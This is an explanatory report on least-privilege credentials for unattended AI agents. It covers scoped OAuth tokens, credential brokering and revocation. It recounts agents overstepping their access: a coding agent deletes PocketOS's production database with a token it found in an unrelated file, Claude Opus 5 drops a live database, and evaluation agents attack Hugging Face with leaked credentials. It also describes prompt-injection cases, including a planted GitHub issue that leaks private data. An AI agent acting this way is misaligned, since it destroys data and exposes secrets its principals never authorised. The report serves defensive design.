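# Least-privilege credentials for autonomous AI agents: software enforcement compared with cryptographic and hardware guarantees

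## What decides what an unattended agent can change?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the processes it starts. A tool can be a command line, a file editor, a database client or a call to a web service. The model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Some agents work with a person who approves each risky step. An unattended agent runs on a schedule or inside an automated pipeline, and nobody approves its individual actions as they happen.

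What an unattended agent can change depends much less on its task than on the credentials it can reach and the software around it. A credential is data, such as a key or a token, that a service accepts as proof that a caller may act. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A scoped credential covers only named resources and actions, for a set period. Least privilege is the practice of giving a program only the access its job requires.

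Existing access controls suit agents poorly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that agents reach resources through controls that engineers designed for people and services. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary service account runs a stable program against resources known beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it goes, partly based on text it has just read. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) add in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that nobody can fully know in advance which permissions an agent will need, and that the threat of punishment does not deter it.

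### A nightly documentation agent

Suppose a small software company runs one unattended agent. Every night it reads the day's code changes and customer tickets, updates the documentation in one repository (a store of files with their history), and adds rows to one reporting table in the company database. A developer set it up in an afternoon, so it runs under their account, on the same machine where their keys are stored.

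| | What the job needs | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Read one; write to its documentation folder | Every repository the developer can write to, including production code |
| Database | Add rows to one table | Every table the developer's password opens, with the right to alter or delete |
| Cloud account | Nothing | Servers and backups |
| Local files | One working folder | The developer's files, saved keys and the harness's own settings |
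| Signing key | Nothing | The private key with which the developer signs code and access grants |
| Network | The model provider, the code host, the database | Any address |
| Time | About an hour a night | As long as the keys stay valid |

The job doesn't require anything in the right-hand column. The keys were already on the machine, and using them was easier than making new ones.

### From the model's output to the altered record

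Follow a single row on its way into the reporting table.

1. The model writes a structured request that names a tool, here the database client, and its arguments: the table and the values. So far nothing outside the model has changed.
2. The harness reads the request, compares it with whatever rules it has, and either runs the tool or refuses.
3. The tool runs as a process under an account on the operating system, which determines the files the process can open and the addresses it can contact. The process picks up a credential and sends the request.
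4. The database service establishes who is calling (authentication) and then whether that caller may make this change (authorization).
5. The service adds the row. The result travels back to the model, which reads it before writing its next request.

Each of these steps can limit what the agent does. The prompt can instruct the model to leave other tables alone, and the harness can refuse calls that name them. The operating system can hide the developer's keys from the process. The credential can cover only one table, and the database can reject requests for anything else. Surapani and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the model proposes a call and something else must authorize or reject it.

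An agent that may run scripts has another route besides the one above. A script can contact the database directly, so a harness rule about the database tool has no effect on it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture from autumn 2026, gives the example of a program that publishes grades. Its call to the course system is not a tool call, so no harness permission applies, and the operating system cannot check whether a grade is correct. The lecture also explains that, contrary to a common belief, an unattended agent does not pause for permission before risky actions unless somebody has built an approval step, because no one is there to ask.

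### Least privilege, complete mediation and deny-by-default

The rules that engineers apply to this path come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They acknowledged that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and proposed eight design principles to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these principles matter most here.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main argument for it is that it limits accidental damage, since an error can affect only what the program can access. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs hold any given privilege. Agents often break this rule when they can choose their own tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which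 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a weaker one would have sufficed. This is a reason to remove the stronger tool rather than just recommend the weaker one.

Small permissions can combine into a large one. Surapani and colleagues mention an agent that is allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email. Together, these permissions let it email the file's contents. The nightly agent has a less obvious version of the same problem because it reads private customer tickets and writes documentation that the public may see.

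Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder include access during start-up, recovery and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. They also distrust systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the only rule about tables is in the harness and a script can bypass the harness, mediation is incomplete.

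Deny-by-default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", means that a system grants access only where someone has given permission. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. A list of prohibitions for the nightly agent would also have to name every sensitive table, including any that colleagues create later. A write registry applies deny-by-default to an agent's changes. It is a list, kept outside the agent's control, of where the agent may write and what kinds of change it may make, and the system refuses everything else.

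### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still allow a harmful one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators let the compiler write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

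Each component did what its designers had intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, without being able to indicate which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

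The nightly agent is a deputy of this kind. It carries the developer's authority and reads tickets that any customer can write. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model complies. This is indirect injection, because the candidate has no access to the system; in direct injection, the attacker types the prompt. A database can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends safeguards outside the model that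 constrain what the system can do.

Models have become much harder to fool since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. These results slightly weaken the pessimistic view, but someone who can file tickets every night soon has more than 15 attempts. As Surapani and colleagues stress, the damage from one success also depends on which credentials the agent holds at that moment, not on how clever the text was.

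Capabilities would have solved the problem at Tymshare, but they seem to solve only part of it for agents. Zagidulin and Caballero hold that combining a resource's name with the permission to use it removes the possibility of confused deputies. This seems right for everything outside the agent's grant, because no wording in a ticket can make a credential for one table open another. Capabilities do not help much inside the grant, where a persuaded agent can still use the permission its job requires to put false instructions into the documentation.

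### Four places for a limit

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to write and can express things that no permission system can, such as "do not touch pages that the legal team is revising", but it does not enforce them. Surapani and colleagues grant that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but a trained model still complies only with some probability. UT Austin cites an agent that erased a live database during a code freeze, which was only a written instruction, while the agent's credentials still allowed the deletion.

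Process-level enforcement uses running software to limit what an agent can do. This software can be the harness, an operating-system sandbox that restricts what a process can see and use, or a gateway that relays requests to a service. The limit lasts only while that software and its host are sound. On the developer's machine, it may not hold, because the harness and the agent's processes share one account, and a process the agent starts may be able to edit the harness's settings.

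The service receiving a request can check permissions itself. This check is also software, with its own bugs and administrators, but it runs outside the agent's machine, so an attacker who takes over the developer's laptop does not automatically control the permission check in the database. However, the service often has only the credential to identify who is making the request. If an unattended agent logs in with the developer's password, the database treats it as the developer and allows it to do whatever the developer may do.

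A cryptographic guarantee is a property that holds as long as a key stays secret, the mathematics is sound and the verifier checks correctly. Signatures can support attenuation, in which a recipient of delegated authority can narrow it but never widen it. They also allow proof of possession, in which a caller shows that it holds a private key, so a copied token alone is useless. A hardware-anchored control keeps the key, or a measurement of the running software, in a chip that ordinary software cannot read or alter. Such a chip can also support attestation, a signed report of what software is running or how a key is stored. Because a clever prompt may extract a secret from an agent, Zagidulin and Caballero want proof-of-possession keys kept in a separate, more predictable component that uses them on the agent's behalf. Even then, proof of possession shows only that the caller controls the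 key, not whether the model had a legitimate reason to make the call.

Where an agent's actions are checked affects which ones can be blocked. Surapani and colleagues trace a calendar assistant asked to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address, and the assistant tries to comply. A check beside the model can inspect the email tool and the recipient, but it can't detect that the request came from an invitation unless another component tracks where text came from. A wrapper around the email tool can require internal recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from an external one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all such messages or let this one through. Only a guard that follows the whole workflow can refuse the message because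 the request came from an invitation. If a call bypasses that guard, only the email service can still refuse it. In general, a check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the resource is harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs both.

### Five conditions for testing a control

Whether a limit holds depends on what has gone wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished features that prevent mistakes from actual protection. They thought such features may make accidents rare, but that it was wrong to claim they provide any security. A wider range of things can go wrong with agents, and five conditions cover most of them.

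1. A mistaken agent. The model misreads a ticket and writes to the wrong table, or deletes a folder that it took for old drafts. Nobody is attacking and all the surrounding software works, so even a crude limit helps if ordinary calls pass through it.

2. An agent steered by prompt injection. An outsider now chooses the goal, but can pursue it only through the model and the tools the model has. The harness and the operating system are still sound. The outsider can reword the text and try again the next night.

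3. An agent process under hostile control. The attacker's own code runs in a process that the agent started, perhaps because the agent installed a malicious software package. This code has no need of the model or of tool calls. It can do whatever the operating system allows that account, which on the developer's machine includes reading the saved keys. Harness rules no longer count for much, while a sandbox may still hold.

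4. A compromised host. The attacker controls the operating system itself and can switch off the harness, the sandbox and any gateway on that machine, and can copy every credential stored there in readable form. The checks that remain are those on other machines, and whatever a separate chip will not release. The attacker may still be able to use a key in such a chip without being able to copy it.

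5. A stolen signing key. Suppose the thief has the key with which the developer signs access grants. The thief can issue new grants from anywhere, with the nightly agent switched off and its host in perfect order. Each forged grant passes the mathematical check, and the service will go on accepting them until somebody notices and withdraws its trust in the key.

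## What has gone wrong when agents held broad credentials?

Several real agents have had the same kind of access as the nightly documentation agent, and some reports about them are detailed enough to compare with the five conditions.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

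The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. This required a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent a single request, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the production data was gone within nine seconds.

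Written rules did not prevent this. Crane reports that Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were both in force, and that when he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible but false account of its behaviour. But the agent did quote one of the rules, which forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of files, unless the user asks for them. That rule doesn't mention cloud storage, which is the kind of gap that deny-by-default avoids.

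Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two statements agree on whose key it was but differ on whether PocketOS could have had a narrower one and on what happened to the backups.

| | Crane, PocketOS | Abdelwahab, Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the token | He created it to add and remove web domains | The customer's token, on the customer's machine |
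| What it allowed | Every operation in every environment | Everything in the account |
| Narrower tokens | Railway offers none | Railway offers several, but did not make the right choice obvious |
| Backups | On the same volume, so lost with it | Railway also keeps off-site copies; the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Data | Three months missing after a restore from an old copy | All recovered |

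So the token belonged to PocketOS, and nobody had given it to the agent. Both sides may be partly right about narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, as well as OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application specific permissions. Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of operation, which none of those three token types offers. A token for the production environment alone would have kept the agent out of other projects, but it would probably still have allowed the deletion.

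The dispute about backups comes largely from timing. Crane wrote when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible, and he cited the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS had its data back two days later, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* attributes the news of the recovery to both Crane and Railway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses what appears to be the same case and says the backups could not be recovered, which Railway's statement contradicts. During the outage, customers arrived on Saturday to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

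Jarmak's main argument holds despite the error about the backups, because one credential could reach both the data and the copies meant to survive its loss. Jarmak writes that "authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where the blast radius is everything a mistake can affect before the system requires a new authorization.

The agent here was mistaken, the mildest of the five conditions, and any of several limits would have changed the outcome. The request would have failed if the token could only edit domains, or if a sandbox had hidden the file containing the token. A delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but the API carried them out at once. Abdelwahab says the API now waits 48 hours too. A delay works whether the caller is confused or malicious, provided somebody notices in time, but it doesn't stop an agent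 from copying or publishing data.

### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

At PocketOS, the agent found a key that nobody had meant it to use. Three months later, a developer deliberately gave an agent access to a production database.

A developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), the agent was free to explore the code, run commands and repair the database's structure without asking. The title quotes what the agent told the developer, roughly "The database is destroyed. I am to blame". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July 2026 and relies on the developer's own report.

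The agent deleted the live database through Prisma, a tool that plans and applies changes to a database's structure. Madden (2026), who writes for the company that makes Prisma, explains how this can happen in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. To plan a change, earlier versions of Prisma replay all previous changes in a second, disposable database, which shows what the real one should look like. Prisma wipes the disposable database at the start of every run without asking, because it should contain nothing of value. With a provider such as Supabase, the user supplies the disposable database's address by hand, and the agent supplied the live database's address instead.

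Prisma dropped all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about the tools it covered. It then started rebuilding the structure from an outdated set of changes, so it did not recreate two tables missing from that set. The agent noticed the damage and reported it. Backups and other sources supplied most of the lost content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

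This agent also made a mistake. Opus 5 has strong results against prompt injection, but resisting planted instructions evidently doesn't prevent a model from confusing two addresses.

A narrower credential is harder to specify here than at PocketOS because the job included repairing the database's structure, which required permission to alter tables. Limiting which database the agent could reach would have helped. If its credentials had worked only on a test copy, the same mistake would have destroyed only that copy, and a person or a separate program could have applied finished changes to the live database. A harness rule that checked for commands such as "drop" or "truncate" would probably have missed the command the agent ran, which is normally used to compare two database structures.

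Madden describes such cases as failures of tools more than of agents. Prisma 8 no longer uses a disposable database, which prevents this particular mistake. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds production keys from opening its own connection and running any command.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration, May 2025

Nobody was attacking PocketOS or the website's developer, but the security firm Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could exploit similarly broad access. Its researchers used an agent connected to GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. An MCP server is the program that provides the tools, and GitHub publishes one for its service.

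Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has one public repository and several private ones, and who has connected an agent to the whole account. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. The attacker files one that contains instructions for the agent, which the agent reads when the user asks it to look through the open issues. In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus read the planted issue and copied material from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one. The material included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary.

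The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own repositories, and Invariant Labs sells a product that guards against such attacks. Still, the mechanism is simple enough to judge without relying on the firm. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, which gave the agent access to private data because it worked on the user's account. For the same reason, Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by correcting the server's code. Claude Desktop, the program running the model, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users select "Always Allow" and stop watching.

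The condition here is prompt injection. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak, because the agent could not have fetched anything private, whatever instructions the issue contained. Invariant Labs recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, but it considers ordinary token permissions too rigid and proposes its own rule allowing one repository per session. The nightly documentation agent could obey that rule and still leak, because its private material comes from customer tickets, not a second repository.

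In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a different safeguard, which inspects tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. It would stop an agent from publishing a key, but it presumably would not have stopped this leak, because a salary and a plan to move abroad don't resemble access tokens or other keys.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the agents' shared message board. Agents also obtained administrator credentials for the repository from which OpenAI let them install software packages.

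The closest of the five conditions is an agent process under hostile control, with the agents themselves as the attackers. The match is inexact because no outsider had taken control and the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Narrower credentials at OpenAI would not have disabled keys that someone else had left on the internet. Proof of possession at Hugging Face would have made the copied keys useless, but the agents also exploited the way the site handled uploaded datasets, so an effective block on outside addresses would have helped more.

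### How common are long-lived keys?

Four cases can't show how widespread this kind of access is. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), from the security company Astrix, provides the largest count of credentials in agent tools, covering 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these servers, 88% require credentials. Static keys, which stay valid until somebody replaces or revokes them, are used in 53%, while 8.5% use OAuth, which can supply short-lived tokens with limited permissions. Servers receive 79% of API keys through environment variables, which a program normally passes on to every process it starts.

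Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025. That was about seven months before Astrix published its figures, but many of the services behind MCP servers did not support OAuth. Those servers had to ask users for long-lived API keys because developers had no better credential to give an agent.

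*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked keys and other secrets. The survey found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Leaks of secrets for AI services rose by 81%. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. Anyone who found a valid secret could act with whatever permissions its owner had chosen for it.

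Both companies sell remedies for the problem they measured, and Astrix released its own tool with its results. This is a reason to be wary of how they describe the problem, but less so of their counts, which others can reproduce because the code is public. The samples are a bigger limitation. Astrix looked at open-source servers, so its figures leave out the private connectors companies write for themselves. They also give an unused server the same weight as a popular one. GitGuardian's total can grow because people publish more code, detection improves, or security habits get worse.

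More importantly for least privilege, a survey of how servers receive their keys doesn't measure what the keys allow. A short-lived OAuth token may open an entire account, while a static key may open only one table. Neither company recorded what agents did with the credentials, so the figures show that long-lived keys are common but not how often they lead to damage. That rate can't be estimated from the published incidents either, because people publish the dramatic ones. The only evidence Jarmak found on containing agents was incident reports and accounts from individual organizations, with no controlled comparison of the recommended practices.

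### Four recurring failures

Ganesan, an independent researcher who proposes hardware-held keys for agents, compared five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and identified four classes of failure. The five include the GitHub demonstration but not PocketOS or the Opus 5 case, which makes those two a useful test of whether the classes apply more widely.

Ambient bearer secrets are credentials that the agent, its subprocesses and other code on the machine can read, and that work from anywhere. The PocketOS token is a clear example. Ganesan also describes the 2025 attack on Nx, a software package, in which malicious versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The attacker controlled a process running on each machine, and the malicious code used AI tools it found there to help search for secrets. It would have had much less to steal if usable keys had not been stored on disk.

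Controls inside the agent run in the same process they are supposed to constrain, so whatever subverts the agent can subvert them too. In some of the attacks Ganesan reviews, settings files in a repository bypassed the prompts that ask users whether to trust that repository. The written rules at PocketOS were weaker still because they depended entirely on the model following them.

A credential's scope is over-broad when it allows far more than the task requires and lasts far longer. Over-broad scope accounts for most of the damage at PocketOS and all of the GitHub leak. The Opus 5 case is a less clear example, because the job did require permission to alter tables, but the credential gave access to the live database. A reviewer who checked only the permitted operations might have approved that credential.

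Missing attribution means a service cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human user, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it. Ganesan's incidents support this class least, since none of the paper's five root causes is a failure of attribution. PocketOS is better evidence, because Railway's API, as Abdelwahab explains, treated the deletion like any command from a person or an automated pipeline. If the request had identified its sender as an agent, Railway could have required a person's approval before carrying it out. Madden says Prisma has done this since version 6.15, blocking its most destructive commands when it detects an agent until a human consents. This works only when Prisma recognises the caller as an agent, and a bearer token doesn't provide that information.

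## How does a scoped credential limit an agent?

OAuth tokens can carry the information that the PocketOS token lacked, such as whether the caller is an agent and which operations it may perform. Many are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of named fields called claims. A program called an authorization server issues the tokens.

Suppose the company with the nightly documentation agent runs an authorization server and has a database that accepts JWTs. A token for adding rows to the reporting table might contain the following.

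| Part | Claim | Value | What the database can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `iss` | The company's authorization server | Tokens from anyone else |
| Subject | `sub` | The developer | Anything the developer may not do |
| Actor | `act` | The nightly agent | Agents with no work there |
| Audience | `aud` | The database | Tokens meant for the code host |
| Scope | `scope`, or `actions` in a structured permission | Add rows | Reading, altering, deleting |
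| Resource | `identifier` in a structured permission | The reporting table | Requests for other tables |
| Expiry | `exp` | 60 minutes after issue | Late requests |

The signature lets the database check the token without contacting the issuer. A claim limits the agent only if the database checks it. The audience claim, which names the service a token is meant for, is easy to overlook. If the code host also accepted tokens meant for the database, anyone who took over the database could collect incoming tokens and use them to access the code host.

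Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the developer, so the database cannot tell whether the developer or the agent made a request. Delegation addresses this by naming the developer as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the nightly agent hands work to a second agent, the new token can list the second agent as the current actor and nest the nightly agent inside as an earlier one. However, a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so listing them helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't restrict what the second agent can do.

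A scoped credential limits an agent only if the agent has its own identity. In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to give each agent a stable identity with a named human owner, and to put time limits on its permissions instead of creating a new identity for every task.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Token exchange is the standard way to obtain such a token. Each night a launcher, a small program outside the agent's control, sends the authorization server a request like this one, shown without its encoding and type labels:

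```
grant_type             token-exchange
subject_token          (token identifying the developer)
actor_token            (token identifying the nightly agent)
audience               reporting-database
authorization_details  [{ "type": "table_access",
                          "actions": ["insert"],
                          "identifier": "nightly_report" }]
```

The authorization server first checks who is asking. Jones and colleagues warn that if it skips this step, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it for others. The server then validates both tokens. The developer's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which lists who is allowed to act for the developer. If the company's policy permits the request, the server returns a new token and its lifetime in seconds, here 3,600. The launcher gives the agent only this new token, not the developer's.

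The standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that the authorization server's policy determines whether it is. The request itself can also make the token broader than necessary. If the launcher requests "read" and "write" at both the code host and the database in one request, it requests all four combinations. A separate exchange for each service avoids this.

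### Structured permissions

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short string such as "read". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that such strings cannot express a request for permission to read one directory and write to a single file in it. Their standard adds a request field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured permissions. Each permission has a type that determines which other fields it may contain.

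Every action listed in a permission entry applies to every data type listed in it. An entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" therefore lets a program change the contacts. The request needs two entries to let the program only read contacts and only write photos. The documentation agent would likewise need one entry for reading the repository and another for writing to the documentation folder.

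An authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field instead of ignoring that part, which is another case of deny-by-default. A program can request less than the user approved without changing the original approval, so a launcher could hold one approval and request a narrower token for each job. However, no general method exists for checking that one permission is narrower than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. For example, "write" may include reading at one service but not at another.

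### Intersecting two sets of permissions

Cloud providers offer a simpler way to narrow authority. On Amazon Web Services, a program can take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, for a limited session. Whoever starts the session can attach a session policy, a second set of permissions, and the session receives only what appears in both. Suppose the nightly agent also has to upload finished pages to the company's website:

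- The role allows reading backups, writing website files and restarting servers.
- The session policy allows writing website files and deleting servers.
- The session can write website files.

The agent cannot delete servers, even though the session policy lists that permission, because the role never included it. A careless session policy therefore cannot add authority. The launcher must start the session and give the agent only the resulting credential, because an agent that held the role's own credential could start another session without a session policy and get all of the role's permissions.

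GitHub's installation tokens similarly limit access to code. A company installs an app with certain permissions on certain repositories. A program can then request a one-hour token for some of those repositories and permissions, and the token cannot exceed what the installation allows. This kind of token would have stopped the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated.

Silverlock, writing for the network company Cloudflare, extends the idea to a whole task. A person writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system keeps only the permissions that are in the template, held by whoever started the task, and already granted to the agent. It then applies any rules set by the owners of the data. The resulting limit lasts for the whole task, and an agent that needs more access has to wait for someone to authorize a new task.

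### Scopes are only as fine as the service offers

The main limit of all these mechanisms is that a credential can restrict an agent only in ways the service enforces. Lodderstedt and colleagues let the service define the permitted values of every field. Their format could therefore describe a token for editing domains at Railway, but Railway would have to build and enforce that permission before anyone could request it. Programs also have no standard way to find out which structured permissions a service offers, though *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one.

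This limit affects half of the documentation agent's job. Common databases can let an account add rows to one table and do nothing else, which is what the agent needs. But GitHub's permission to write files covers a whole repository, so a token that lets the agent update the documentation folder also lets it change the production code in the same repository. The company could move the documentation into its own repository so that GitHub can enforce the separation. Otherwise, other software has to check which files the agent changes, and the token still grants more access than the job requires.

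### How much smaller is the reach?

A rough sum shows what narrowing can achieve. Suppose the developer's key works on 40 repositories, allows 6 kinds of action and lasts 90 days, while a task token covers 1 repository and 2 actions for 1 hour. Multiplying resources, actions and hours gives:

- Developer's key: 40 × 6 × (90 × 24) = 518,400 resource-action-hours
- Task token: 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 resource-action-hours

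Most of the 259,200-to-1 ratio comes from the token's shorter life, which contributes a factor of 2,160. The cuts in repositories and actions contribute the remaining factor of 120. A shorter life helps against a thief who finds an old key in a log file, but a mistaken agent does its damage while the token is valid, so only the factor of 120 limits that damage. The agent also gets a new token every night, which brings its total over 90 days to 180.

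The sum measures how much an agent can reach but not how much harm it could do. An hour of permission to read a public page counts the same as an hour of permission to delete the production code, although the deletion might take seconds. The sum also treats permissions as independent, so it doesn't account for the danger of combinations such as reading private tickets while writing public pages.

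### Keeping the secret away from the model

A narrow token can still leak if the agent holds it. Credential brokering keeps the secret in a separate proxy:

1. The model asks to add a row. Its request contains no credential.
2. The proxy compares the table, the action and the values with the permissions for this task.
3. If they fit, the proxy attaches the credential and sends the request to the database.
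4. The database's answer returns through the proxy, without the credential.

Silverlock adds that the proxy must finalize the complete request before approving it and then send exactly that version. Otherwise, the arguments could change between approval and sending. The caller's signature may not prevent this, because DPoP, a common proof-of-possession scheme, covers a request's address and type but not its contents.

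Brokering prevents some attacks completely. A planted instruction cannot make a model reveal a key that it has never received. The proxy can also enforce finer rules than the service does, for example by refusing changes outside the documentation folder. That rule depends on the proxy's software and holds only if the agent has no other credential for the repository.

A proxy still leaves several risks. An agent can misuse a key without stealing it if the proxy will use the key on request, so a proxy with broad rules would still have carried out the PocketOS deletion. The proxy must also identify which task is calling, or hostile code on the same machine can send it requests. A script might bypass the proxy and connect to a service directly, so Silverlock also calls for a network control that blocks other routes. And a proxy that stores the secrets of many agents is an attractive target, so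 it should run on a separate machine, or at least under a separate account.

Leaks to approved destinations are harder to prevent. Silverlock proposes a "Trust Ratchet", which permanently removes some of a task's permissions once it reads protected data. In the worked example, a nightly finance agent fetches a settlement report. Before releasing the report to the agent, the harness removes the agent's access to an outside support desk. The agent later reads a planted instruction in a ledger to send the account history to that desk. The harness blocks the transfer, although the original grant included the support desk. The agent can still post its results internally, but only as numbers and status codes in a fixed format.

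Silverlock describes this design but reports no tests of it. The design seems well suited to the finance agent, which outputs only a few numbers. The nightly agent writes documentation in free text, so it could still put part of a customer's ticket on a public page. Revoking its write permission once it has read the tickets would prevent the leak but also keep it from doing its job. Silverlock acknowledges that the design cannot prevent leaks through an output format that is too loose.

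### Expiry and revocation

Revocation is meant to end a token's authority before it expires. This is difficult with self-contained tokens because the database can check them without asking the issuer. If someone revokes a 60-minute token at a random moment during its life, it stays usable for another 30 minutes on average.

The database can close this gap by checking a live list, or by querying the authorization server about each token it receives, which OAuth standardizes as token introspection. This adds a step to every request and makes the database depend on the authorization server. Whenever the server is down, the database must refuse requests or accept the risk. Shorter token lifetimes are a compromise. A 5-minute lifetime reduces the average to two and a half minutes, but the launcher has to renew the token throughout the job. Silverlock requires each renewal to check the task's original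 limits, so that renewal cannot extend the task indefinitely.

Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a single event that creates no lasting link between the original token and the new one. If the company revokes the developer's token, the agent's token may therefore keep working unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. Microsoft recommends rehearsing an agent's shutdown and checking that its tokens stop working.

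These measures matter most for stolen or forgotten credentials. They would have made little difference at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

### Checking authority again at the moment of the change

Even a live check can come too early, because the approval may lapse during the several minutes an agent spends preparing a change before submitting it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes a software release in which someone withdraws the only approval at the last moment. The files and the target haven't changed, so a check for changed files passes and the release goes out.

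Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published advisories about now-fixed flaws in three agent products: Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 5 of them, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. In one case, the user approved a command without seeing its hidden arguments. A later check would not have fixed these 12 unless it also compared the approved action with the one about to run.

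The proposed remedy, commit-time authorization, does both. At the moment of the change, the service must have at least one justification that meets five conditions:

- The approval is still in force and covers this exact change.
- The facts it relied on still hold.
- Any earlier steps it depended on have finished.
- The request matches the approved change.
- Nobody has cancelled the route by which the request arrived.

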